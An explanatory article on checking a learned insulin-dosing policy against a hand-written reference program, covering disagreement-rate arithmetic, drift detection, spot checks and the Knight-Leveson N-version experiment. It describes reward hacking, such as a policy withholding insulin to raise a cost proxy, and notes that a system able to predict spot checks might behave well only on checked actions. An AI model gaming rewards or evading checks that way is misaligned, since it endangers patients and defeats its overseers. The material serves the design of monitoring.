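# Running a non-learned reference implementation beside a learned system to check its alignment

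## What a reference implementation is and what it is compared with

A reference implementation is a program written in explicit rules or classical algorithms to do the same job as another program, so that people can compare their outputs. Software testers have used second programs in this way since at least the early 1980s. The practice has a new purpose when the other program is a learned system, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward. Engineers can read the reference's rules, but they cannot tell from a network's weights why it chose a dose, a price or a steering angle. Running the reference alongside the network gives them an ongoing check on its outputs and perhaps also on its alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its designers intended.

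### One input through two programs

Insulin dosing is a convenient example because both learned and hand-written programs can do it. People with type 1 diabetes do not produce insulin, the hormone that controls blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which harms health over the years, and too much makes it too low, which can cause coma or death. A wearable sensor can measure glucose every five minutes and a pump can deliver insulin, so a program can use the sensor's readings to choose the dose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) built programs of both kinds and ran them on simulated patients.

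The learned system is a policy, a function from the current situation to an action, implemented as a neural network and trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the policy doses a simulated patient, a reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the network towards doses that score higher. The network receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each, and outputs the insulin dose to deliver now.

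One of the hand-written programs, the basal-bolus controller, imitates what a careful patient does by hand. A slow background supply of insulin, the basal rate, runs all day. At a meal the program adds a larger dose, the bolus:

bolus = carbohydrate / CR + (glucose − target) / CF

The carbohydrate ratio CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor CF is how much one unit is expected to lower glucose. The program includes the second term only if the patient has not eaten in the past three hours; otherwise it would correct twice for the same meal.

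The simulated patient that Fox and colleagues label adult#001 has a CR of 9.92 and a CF of 35.70. In this example, the patient's glucose is 200 mg/dL, and the target is 140, the value that *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Estimating Long-term Treatment Effects* (2022) uses for its control group. The patient last ate five hours ago and is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. The first term is 6.05 units and the second is 1.68, so the bolus is 7.73 units. The basal supply hardly matters here because five minutes' worth would be less than 0.2 units even if all of this patient's 50.42 daily units were basal. The network receives the same situation as 96 numbers and, in this example, outputs 1.5 units.

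Both doses go to the comparator, the component that determines whether two outputs count as different. Two real numbers almost never match exactly, so the comparator needs a tolerance. One unit would be a defensible choice, since one unit lowers this patient's glucose by about 36 mg/dL. These doses differ by more than six units, so the comparator records a disagreement. The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the comparator records a disagreement.

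The two programs disagree here because the patient announced the meal only to the basal-bolus program. Fox and colleagues designed the network to infer meals from the glucose readings that follow, so half an hour later it may well be delivering the insulin that the formula prescribed at once. To compare only the dosing, an engineer has to announce the meal to both programs, compare total insulin over several hours, or pick another reference. Fox and colleagues also ran a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which needs no announcement. It computes the dose from the current distance between glucose and its target, the accumulated past distance, and the rate of change. According to *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), commercial insulin devices widely use controllers of this type.

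### A second program in place of the right answer

If there were a list of correct doses, the comparator could use it and nobody would need a second program. Testers call any source they treat as giving the correct output an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. The literature review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) contrasts a function that identifies leap years, where the right answers are known, with most real programs, where they are unknown in advance and laborious to work out by hand. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, assumes for its definitions a "ground truth" oracle that gives the right answer on every input, but adds that "in all but the most trivial cases" nobody can know it.

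The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described the extreme case as programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". In 1981 Davis and Weyuker proposed a way to test such programs. A different team independently writes the program again, perhaps in a different language, and the testers run both versions on the same input and treat agreement as a pass. Davis and Weyuker called the second version a pseudo-oracle. In Barr and colleagues' formal definition, a pseudo-oracle accepts a test on input x exactly when f₁(x) = f₂(x), where f₁ and f₂ are separately produced programs.

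That condition does not include the correct answer. Both programs may contain the same mistake and pass, or the second program may be the faulty one. For this reason, *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) treats a mismatch among its accepted programs as a disagreement rather than proof of a wrong answer.

N-version programming extends the idea by having several teams build programs from one specification and using a voting mechanism to choose among the outputs when they differ. With only two programs, there is no majority when they differ, so the comparator can detect the difference but cannot determine which output is correct. Running a reference beside a learned system is this two-program case, except that people wrote one program and trained the other. Whether that makes their mistakes independent has to be tested, and even separately written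 programs share some mistakes.

There may also be no single correct reference, which matters more for alignment than for ordinary testing. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single ground truth for a software system, since one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. The bolus rule is an example. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) uses a nearly identical formula, but applies the correction term whenever glucose exceeds 150 mg/dL, with no three-hour wait. For adult#001 at 200 mg/dL with the same 60-gram meal, this time two hours after a snack, Fox's version outputs a bolus of 6.05 units and the other outputs 7.73. Both are hand-written imitations of what patients do, yet a comparator with a one-unit tolerance would flag the difference between them.

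### Error, drift and misalignment

When the comparator flags a difference and the learned system is at fault, the repair depends on the kind of fault.

An ordinary error is a wrong output from a system whose objective is right. For example, a patient eats two meals close together, the network treats the second rise in glucose as the end of the first, and it calculates too small a dose. More training data with closely spaced meals might fix this.

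Drift is a change over time in a system's behaviour or in the inputs it receives. A patient's response to insulin can change over the years, which Fox and colleagues list among the things their simulator may fail to capture. A network trained on the old responses then chooses doses that suit those responses and not the patient's current ones. The reference also becomes outdated if nobody updates CR and CF, so the comparator detects this kind of drift only where the two programs' errors differ. It works better when retraining has changed the network, because the reference has not changed.

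Testers can handle that second case with less work by recording a system's past outputs and comparing new ones with them. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out that recordings expose later changes but cannot expose faults the recorded version already had, because that version's behaviour has become the standard. A separately written reference can expose both.

Misalignment means that a system competently pursues something other than what its designers intended. The true reward is the outcome the designers want, and the proxy reward is the measurable quantity that training maximises. Designers use proxies because real tasks involve many conflicting aims and a proxy is easier to measure or optimise (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*). In the insulin task in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the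 true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. A policy can raise that proxy by withholding insulin. Such a policy is working as trained, so more training on the same reward would make matters worse. The basal-bolus formula has no term for price, so it still prescribes 7.73 units at the meal, and the policy's doses are repeatedly lower than the formula's.

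Scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true reward is called reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues make "badly" precise by means of a base policy, an accepted way of acting. Write J(π, R) for the discounted true reward that a policy π collects over time, and π₀ for the base policy. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking when

J(π, R) < J(π₀, R)

They also require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Without that condition, any absurd objective would count as a hacked proxy. Their base policy for insulin is a neural network that imitates a PID controller. It provides a performance baseline, but it is not a reference in the sense defined above because its behaviour also comes from training.

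The arithmetic of a reward can also create a wrong objective by accident. Fox and colleagues used the negative of a risk score as the reward, so every five-minute step lowers the total. A policy therefore gets the highest total by ending the simulation early, which happens when glucose reaches an unsafe level. They noticed the flaw and added a penalty of 100,000 for glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL.

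Which reward is the true one depends on whose interests count. Pan and colleagues use the same simulator with the roles reversed. Their proxy is health risk, and their true reward is the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits, for a patient who cannot easily pay. A policy could satisfy designers who chose one version of the true reward and be misaligned according to those who chose the other. The basal-bolus formula would be little help in Pan and colleagues' version, because it doesn't account for cost either.

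The log of comparisons may help show, as a first hint, which fault is present. Errors would probably be scattered, drift would probably raise the disagreement rate over weeks or months, and misalignment would probably push the doses in one direction from the first day. A badly calibrated sensor could also push the doses in one direction from the first day.

### Exact, approximate and partial references

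How much a disagreement means depends on the grade of the reference. An exact reference defines correct behaviour. If a clinic has adopted the bolus formula as its dosing rule and wants a network that only reproduces it, any difference beyond rounding is an error in the network. The previous version of a program is often used as an exact reference. Barr and colleagues say regression testing assumes that the old version can serve as the oracle for existing functions. When the requirements change, the old version remains an exact reference only for inputs the change doesn't affect.

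An approximate reference is usually right but weaker than the system beside it. Both hand-written controllers are approximate references for the policy of Fox and colleagues. A PID controller responds only after glucose has changed, which is often too late for a meal, and without safety modifications it can deliver too much insulin. Fox and colleagues trained the policy to do better, and they report lower risk in simulation. Some disagreement between the policy and the controllers is therefore intended, but the comparator cannot distinguish an improvement from a fault.

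A partial reference covers only some outputs or constraints. A bolus calculator gives no dose between meals, and *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* pairs one with a PID controller. A narrower program might produce no doses and only reject any insulin while glucose is below 70 mg/dL, the threshold Fox and colleagues use for hypoglycaemia. That program is a checker, which tests whether a proposed answer is acceptable without producing one itself. A strict checker can still miss many errors. For example, the rule that every leap year is divisible by 4 catches a program that reports 2027 as a leap year but passes one that reports 1900, which was not a leap year.

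Whether a reference implementation is exact, approximate or partial depends on the task as well as the program. The same bolus formula is exact for the clinic that adopted it, approximate for a learned policy meant to outperform it, and partial for a task that includes controlling glucose overnight.

### What makes a reference worth consulting

A reference is useful first because someone can inspect it. The two versions of the bolus rule differed by 1.68 units, and a reader with both formulas can trace the gap to a single condition in a minute or two. Nobody can do that with the network, but when the two systems disagree, the reference's output can still be fully explained.

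A reference implementation should also stay the same unless a person edits it. Fox and colleagues replaced their simulator's default values of CR and CF with 500 and 1,800, each divided by the patient's total daily insulin, a rule that came from a clinical consultation. The change is on record, and anyone can check that a daily total of 50.42 gives a CR of 9.92. A network that keeps training can change its doses without anyone deciding that it should.

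The hardest requirement to meet is the last one, that nobody has trained or tuned the reference on the objective under suspicion. Fox and colleagues chose the PID settings that minimised each patient's risk score, and the policy's reward is built on the same score. They acknowledge that this score does not penalise excess insulin. If someone suspects that it is the wrong objective for that reason, agreement between the policy and the PID controller is weak reassurance. The controller's simplicity reduces this problem, since three weights and a target can express far fewer strategies than a network can. The basal-bolus formula is less dependent on the score because its parameters come from a clinical rule, although Fox and colleagues also observed that these values performed better in the simulator than the defaults. The PID controller is still a good reference for checking whether a policy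 is saving money on insulin, because its tuning did not take price into account.

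## What disagreement and agreement can tell

A comparator's log contains inputs, pairs of outputs and a flag wherever the two outputs differ. It usually doesn't contain the correct answers, so it doesn't directly show the learned system's error rate, though some arithmetic can give partial information about it.

### From disagreement rate to error rate

The simplest case is a decision with two possible outputs, for example whether an insulin pump should suspend delivery for the next five minutes. Write e_L for the error rate of the learned system, e_R for that of the reference and d for the disagreement rate. Write c for the rate of coincident failure, when both programs are wrong on the same input. With two possible outputs, the programs disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The learned system is wrong alone on a share e_L − c of inputs, and the reference is wrong alone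 on a share e_R − c, so

d = e_L + e_R − 2c

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derived the same relation for agreement rates in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. The programs being compared can be "learned or manually constructed", so the relation applies to a network run beside a hand-written reference.

Running both programs is enough to measure d, and tests with known answers can supply e_R. That leaves two unknowns, e_L and c, in one equation. But c cannot exceed e_R, because every coincident failure is also a failure of the reference. Putting e_R in place of c gives an upper bound:

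e_L ≤ d + e_R

e_L is at most d + e_R, because whenever the learned system is wrong, either the reference differs from it, which adds to d, or the reference is wrong too, which adds to e_R. Since c cannot be negative, e_L is also at least d − e_R. These bounds are mainly useful when the reference is close to exact. If d is 0.5% and e_R is 0.1%, e_L is at most 0.6%. If d is 10.8% and e_R is 10%, e_L could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, a range too wide to be much use.

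Most programs have more than two possible outputs, and then both can be wrong and still differ. Write s for the rate at which both give the same wrong answer. Only these failures look like agreement, so

d = e_L + e_R − c − s

If the two programs always give the same wrong answer when both fail, s equals c and the two-output formula applies. If they never do, s is zero and every error by either program causes a disagreement. The upper bound on e_L holds in both cases. Agreement is better evidence when many wrong answers are possible, so two programs that agree on 7.73 units are less likely to both be wrong than two that agree on "yes".

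Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, starts from the fact that two experts who disagree cannot both be entirely correct, while two who agree completely could both be right about everything or both be wrong about everything. Disagreement can therefore trigger an alarm before anyone knows the right answers, and Corrada-Emmanuel builds such alarms for language models that grade other models. In the pump example, the programs' error rates, e_L and e_R, must add up to at least the disagreement rate d, so a disagreement rate of 10.8% proves that at least one program is wrong on at least 5.4% of inputs. If the specification allows each program an error rate of 5%, at least one has failed it.

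### Which program is at fault

Suppose the programs' errors are independent, so that c = e_L × e_R, and the reference is wrong on 10% of inputs. The table gives the expected results for 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, for a good learned system and a poor one.

| | e_L = 1% | e_L = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the learned system wrong | 90 | 1,800 |
| Only the reference wrong | 990 | 800 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 200 |
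| Both right | 8,910 | 7,200 |
| Disagreements | 1,080 (10.8%) | 2,600 (26%) |
| Disagreements where the learned system is at fault | 8.3% | 69.2% |

The good system is at fault in only about 8% of disagreements. An engineer who investigates them one by one will find about eleven mistakes by the reference for every mistake by the system, and will soon need a way to sort the flags. The poor system is at fault in about 69% of disagreements, even though it is checked against the same reference.

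A flag is still informative in the first case, since a flagged output is eight times as likely to be wrong as an average one. Agreement is also informative, since only 10 of the 8,920 outputs on which the two systems agree are wrong, about 1 in 900, compared with 1 in 100 overall.

### What agreement hides

Those figures depend on independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express coincident failure in terms of ρ, the correlation between the two sets of errors:

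c = e_L e_R + ρ √(e_L(1 − e_L) e_R(1 − e_R))

They derive it for pairs of language models that judge false claims, but the algebra applies to any two programs run on the same inputs. If the learned system errs on 1% of inputs and the reference on 10%, a correlation of 0.2 between their errors raises c from 0.1% to 0.7%. The reference then exposes only 30% of the learned system's errors, compared with 90% under independence. d falls from 10.8% to 9.6%, but an engineer who doesn't know e_L could not tell from d that anything was wrong. At these error rates the correlation cannot exceed about 0.3, and at that point the reference exposes none of the learned system's errors. The size of c for real programs has to be determined empirically.

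It is also easy to assume independence by mistake. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises earlier work for treating errors that are independent given the true answer as if they were independent overall. Suppose the pump should suspend insulin on 10% of inputs. The network misses a tenth of those and makes no other errors, so e_L is 1%. The reference misses half of them and wrongly suspends on about 5.6% of the rest, so e_R is 10%. Even if the misses are independent among the inputs that call for suspension, c is 10% × 10% × 50%, or 0.5%. That is five times the product of the overall error rates, because both programs err more often on inputs that call for suspension.

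If the errors really are independent overall and e_R is known, engineers can solve for the learned system's error rate:

e_L = (d − e_R) / (1 − 2e_R)

With d at 10.8% and e_R at 10%, this gives an e_L of 1%. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in e_R. If e_R were really 9.5%, the same disagreement rate would imply an e_L of 1.6%.

A third program removes the need to know e_R. Platanios and colleagues show that if three programs make independent errors and each does better than chance, their pairwise agreement rates determine their error rates exactly. In the example, adding a second reference that is wrong on 5% of inputs would make the pairwise disagreement rates 10.8%, 5.9% and 14%, and only error rates of 1%, 10% and 5% fit all three. But when Platanios and colleagues tried this on three classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories, and whose errors were not independent, the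 estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were outside the possible range. Another method, which looks for the least dependent errors that fit the agreement rates, was off by only 0.5 points when applied to four classifiers.

Experts can find out which system is right more often by labelling some inputs with the correct answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that they need to label only a sample of the inputs on which the two systems disagree. When two models give the same output, they are both right or both wrong, so that input contributes nothing to the difference between their error rates. That difference can therefore be no larger than d, the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. In Balachandran's tests on model updates that needed labels, estimating the difference this way took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when inputs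 were sampled uniformly. The tests compared old models with their replacements, but the same reasoning applies to a network and a hand-written reference.

The difference between the error rates does not give e_L itself. Someone who labels all 1,080 disagreements in the table's first case and assumes that the agreements are correct will estimate e_L at 0.9%, or at 0.3% if the correlation is 0.2, when it is really 1%. People who evaluate medical tests face the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes an example of "discrepant resolution" and its problems. To estimate e_L, the expert also has to label a random sample of the agreements.

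Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without labels, that two models share some errors. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. In their example, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. Only those 6 shared errors can be proved, because the answers in the other 4 pairs are consistent and look correct without labels. Hand-written rules rarely contradict themselves, so the method would probably prove few errors shared by a learned system and its reference.

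### Drift in the disagreement rate

A weak reference makes drift hard to see. Suppose e_L doubles from 1% to 2%, e_R stays at 10% and the errors are independent. The disagreement rate rises only from 10.8% to 11.6%. To distinguish the old rate d₀ from the new rate d₁, the number of comparisons needed is about

n = [1.645 √(d₀(1 − d₀)) + 0.842 √(d₁(1 − d₁))]² / (d₁ − d₀)²

The constant 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real rise at 80%. The formula then gives about 9,500 comparisons. At one decision every five minutes, one patient's pump would take 33 days to produce them, and the actual wait would be longer because neighbouring readings resemble each other. The 9,500 figure also depends on knowing the old rate exactly. If a team has to estimate that rate, it needs about 19,000 comparisons from each period.

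About 800 labelled outputs would be enough to detect the same doubling directly. With a more accurate reference, one with an e_R of 1%, about 1,400 comparisons would be enough. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence by using predictions as provisional labels on many inputs and correcting the resulting bias with a small labelled set. The reference's outputs could serve as the provisional labels, but only if the reference is accurate enough. With e_R at 10% and e_L at 1%, the basic correction would add so much noise that counting the network's errors in the labelled set would give a better estimate.

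The disagreement rate can fall while the learned system gets worse. If all the new errors occur on inputs where the reference is already wrong, d drops from 10.8% to 9.8%. An alarm should therefore respond to changes in both directions. If both programs develop the same new errors, d may not move at all. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists this as a limit of comparing models. It also says that comparing models gives fewer false alarms than indicators based on one model, because a harmless change in the inputs tends to leave the models in agreement. That advantage shrinks when the reference is weak. If the inputs change in a way that raises e_R from 10% to 11% but leaves the network as good as before, d rises to 11.8%, much as it would if the network's error rate had doubled.

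### Replaying stored inputs

Replaying stored inputs can distinguish a change in the model from a change in its inputs. Engineers store a batch of inputs from a period they trust, say January, together with both programs' outputs. In June, when d has risen from 10.8% to 11.6%, they run the January inputs through both programs again. The reference should reproduce its January outputs, because nobody has edited it. If it doesn't, something it depends on has changed, such as a software library or the patient's settings, and the engineers have to restore that before continuing the comparison.

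The learned system's outputs then show what caused the change. If the system now disagrees with the reference on 11.6% of the January inputs, it has changed. If the rate on those inputs is still 10.8% and the individual outputs match the stored ones, the system behaves as it did before and the June inputs are different. Replay cannot show which program handles the June inputs badly, so an expert still has to label some of the disagreements on them.

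Replay also needs fewer examples than live monitoring. The reference's outputs are fixed, so the disagreement rate on the January batch can change only where the network's output changed. Suppose retraining introduced errors on 1% of inputs and changed nothing else. If those errors are independent of the reference's, about nine in ten of the changed outputs will be new disagreements and the rest new agreements. Replaying 800 inputs would produce about eight changed outputs, which is usually enough for a simple statistical test to detect an imbalance that large. Real retraining also fixes some old errors, so the test would need more inputs.

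The stored record has to include everything either program read. For the basal-bolus controller, that means meal announcements and the values of CR and CF as well. Replay is more limited for control tasks, because the January doses partly determined the January readings. It shows what the new network would do in the old situations, but not which situations the network would have created.

### Setting the comparator

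All these rates depend on what the comparator counts as different. For numerical outputs, one fixed tolerance rarely suits every case. The one-unit tolerance suits meal boluses, but it would never flag a missing basal dose, which is far smaller. A common remedy is to allow a difference of a small fixed amount plus a percentage of the reference's output.

The tolerance should also reflect the consequences of a difference. Under the clinical rule that Fox and colleagues used, a child who uses 18 units a day has a correction factor of 100, so a difference of 0.36 units affects that child's glucose as much as one unit affects adult#001's.

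A tolerance weakens the bound on e_L. If the network's dose is within one unit of the reference's, and the reference's is within one unit of the correct dose, the network's dose could still be almost two units off. So with a one-unit tolerance for d and e_R, the bound applies only to network errors of more than two units.

Small differences can also add up unnoticed. A network that doses 0.9 units too low at every meal never triggers a comparator with a one-unit threshold. The comparator should store the signed difference for every input, including those it doesn't flag, so that engineers can see whether the average drifts from zero. For numerical outputs, Corrada-Emmanuel suggests summarising the pairwise differences in a histogram, which would show such a shift.

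Some tasks have several acceptable answers. Two route planners may return different routes of equal length, and an exact comparison would flag them although both are right. The comparator can compare the lengths instead, provided it also checks that both routes are valid. If the output is a list whose order doesn't matter, sorting both lists before comparing them is enough. For estimating e_L, a comparator that is too strict is safer than one that is too loose. Needless flags raise d but the upper bound still holds, whereas the bound can fail if wrong outputs are counted as agreement.

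Someone also has to decide how far the disagreement rate may move before it triggers an alarm. A low threshold catches drift sooner but produces more false alarms. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) compared many detectors on artificial streams of 90,000 inputs with five drifts each. On one stream with abrupt drifts, a detector that monitors only the inputs reacted after 57 inputs on average but raised 100 false alarms. A detector that monitors labelled errors took 731 inputs and raised none. A detector that monitors disagreement among small neural networks took 980 and also raised none, and it needed no labels. Neves and colleagues tuned the detectors with a score that gave 50% of its weight to detecting the drifts, 30% to avoiding false alarms and 20% to speed, though a hospital might choose very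 different weights.

The same disagreement method did worse with decision trees, taking 1,775 inputs on that stream and raising six false alarms. The method retrains copies of the models on deliberately reversed labels and measures how their disagreements change. Neves and colleagues attribute the poor results to the trees' rigidity. That explanation does not count against a hand-written reference, which is rigid by design and needs no retraining for the comparison.

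Repeated checking also causes false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only if the team runs it once, at the planned sample size. A team that checks the log every morning and reacts to the first significant result will get many more false alarms. Balachandran avoids this with confidence sequences, which are ranges for the estimated difference that remain valid however often the team checks. Across more than 14,000 replayed audits, the ranges missed the true value in 0.02% of cases, well below the 5% the design allowed.

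### Spot checks with a costly reference

Some references, such as detailed physical simulations, are too slow or expensive to run on every input. Engineers can run them on a random fraction q of the learned system's n actions. If a fraction p of all actions is bad, any given action is both bad and checked with probability qp, and the chance of catching at least one bad action is

1 − (1 − qp)ⁿ

With q at 1%, p at 1 in 10,000 and n at one million, the chance of catching at least one bad action is about 63%. The million actions include about 100 bad ones, and the 10,000 checks catch one of them on average. Checking 3% of actions raises the chance to 95%.

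This calculation assumes that the reference identifies every bad action it is run on and that people act on its results. If the reference is wrong on 10% of inputs, the 10,000 checks also produce about 1,000 false flags, and the engineers must find the one real error among them. Spot checks are better at finding repeated faults than isolated ones. If the system takes a single disastrous action in the million, checking 1% of actions has a 1% chance of catching it.

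The selection has to be unpredictable, since a system that could tell which actions people would check might behave well only on those. Sarmenta, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied spot-checking as a defense against people who volunteer their computers for a shared project and then sabotage the results. The checking rate can still vary between kinds of action. For example, engineers could check a random 10% of insulin doses above ten units and a random 0.5% of the rest. To estimate the overall error rate, they would then count each error among the large doses 10 times and each error among the rest 200 times.

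### D3M: disagreement without labels or a reference

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), a monitor that uses disagreement but has no hand-written reference. It applies to classifiers, which choose their outputs from a fixed list. The network's last layer produces a probability distribution over scores instead of a single set of scores, so the monitor can draw many alternative sets of predictions from one network.

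Before deployment, D3M takes a batch of inputs that resemble the training data but were not part of it. It draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions, measures how often each differs from the network's main prediction, and records the largest disagreement rate. It repeats this for 1,000 batches. After deployment, it does the same for each batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the largest rate is higher than 90% of those 1,000 rates. It should therefore raise a false alarm on about 10% of batches when the inputs have not changed. The reasoning is that models that fit the old data about equally well will disagree most on inputs where that data did not determine the answer.

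Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets in which the new inputs make the classifier less accurate: heart disease records from other hospitals, a newly collected set of small photographs, and tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data. With 50 inputs per batch, D3M detected the drop in accuracy 69%, 74% and 99% of the time respectively. With 200 inputs, the detection rate was at least 99% on all three. With only 10 heart disease records, it was 38% and varied widely between runs. Detectron, an older disagreement method, had higher detection rates on the first two datasets at 50 inputs (82% and 83%), but it needs the training data and has to retrain models during deployment.

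The reported figures probably overstate D3M's performance somewhat. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected the deterioration, which a hospital could not do before the deterioration happened. They also counted only runs in which the false alarm rate stayed below 10%.

Nguyen and colleagues also used records of more than 200,000 hospital patients to test a classifier that predicts death within 14 days. The records changed over the years, but the classifier's accuracy hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, but they report that methods that measure the distance between old and new inputs often flagged the change. In another test, they trained the classifier on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added patients over 85. Accuracy fell, and D3M raised more alarms as the share of older patients grew.

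D3M's guarantees assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. If a disease became more deadly while patients' records looked the same, nothing would make the comparison models' predictions diverge. These models are also learned. They share one network, training set and objective, and differ only in what the monitor samples from the last layer. If training gave the network a wrong objective, the comparison models would probably have it too, and D3M would record agreement. A hand-written reference is not produced by that training, although its programmers may have made some of the same mistakes.

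## Whether separately built programs fail independently

Since the 1980s, researchers in N-version programming have tested whether the rate of coincident failure, c, is as low as it would be if the programs failed independently, mostly using human-written programs.

### The gain that independence would give

N-version programming borrows an idea from hardware, where engineers install three copies of a part and use the majority output in case one breaks. Copies of one program would all contain the same faults, so separate teams each write their own version without communicating.

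Suppose each version fails on a share p of inputs, independently of the others. A vote among three fails when at least two of them do, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If programs fail independently and each is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, with p equal to 1 in 1,000, a majority of three programs would be wrong on about 3 inputs in a million, and a majority of five on about 1 in 100 million. With only two programs, both would be wrong on p² of inputs, or 1 in a million, and the comparator would flag every other error.

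*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes such a pair on the Airbus A310. Two programs for the aircraft's slats and flaps ran on different microprocessors, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold for longer than a set time. Supporters of the technique also argued that a second version makes testing cheaper, because it can serve as a pseudo-oracle and is unlikely to contain the same faults as the first. Knight and Leveson doubted that shared faults were unlikely, because people working separately on a hard problem often make the same mistakes, for example at boundary conditions.

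### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

To test whether separately built programs fail independently, Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program is part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All the students received 15 sets of inputs with the expected outputs and the same specification, which other researchers had debugged in an earlier experiment. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another.

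Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases were different for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th, the "gold" program, which had already been tested on several million cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's. This comparison would miss a fault that all 28 programs shared, but missing it could only make the count of shared failures too low. Each case represents an unusual event on the radar, so they estimated that the million cases correspond to about twenty years of operation.

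Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

Some of that would happen by chance. Write pᵢ for the failure rate of program i. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

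P₁ = P₀ [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The probability that two or more programs fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the published failure rates, this is about 127 cases in a million. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives the same number. The actual count was ten times higher. Knight and Leveson report z = 100.51, meaning the count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. A z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at their 99% confidence level.

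Some pairs failed together much more often than the total suggests. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 of those cases. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3. Program 20 would therefore have been useless as a reference for catching program 8's errors by giving the right answer, since it was also wrong every time program 8 was.

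One shared fault concerns three points on a straight line. A program can detect them by computing the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end. More than one student handled only one of these angles. The fault made one program fail in 231 cases and another in 37, all of them among the 231. Knight and Leveson saw nothing ambiguous in this part of the specification, and the students had not worked through all the possibilities.

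A shared mistake doesn't always lead to many shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the right answer in exact arithmetic but not always with limited precision. This mistake made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Conversely, Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. An engineer who finds different mistakes in two programs therefore can't conclude that they will fail on different cases.

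### The dispute over the experiment

The reply answers Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They mainly objected that the experiment had not used N-version programming properly. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph called 200 acceptance cases "completely unacceptable" for life-critical systems. Avizienis and Lyu also argued that a problem with a six-page specification left little room for diversity. The specification in their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had 64 pages.

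Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method Avizienis had described in print. The students had tested their own programs, and the 200 cases only screened those programs for the experiment. The programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although Kelly may have chosen difficult cases on purpose. They said the longer specification made the programs more alike because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. They also found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence, rather than only counting identical faults.

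Joseph also objected to Knight and Leveson counting a joint failure whenever a majority of programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. This objection matters more for a comparator than for a voter, because a comparator can flag two different wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that they had repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 outputs, with identical results. Each output is either true or false, so two programs that both get it wrong give the same answer.

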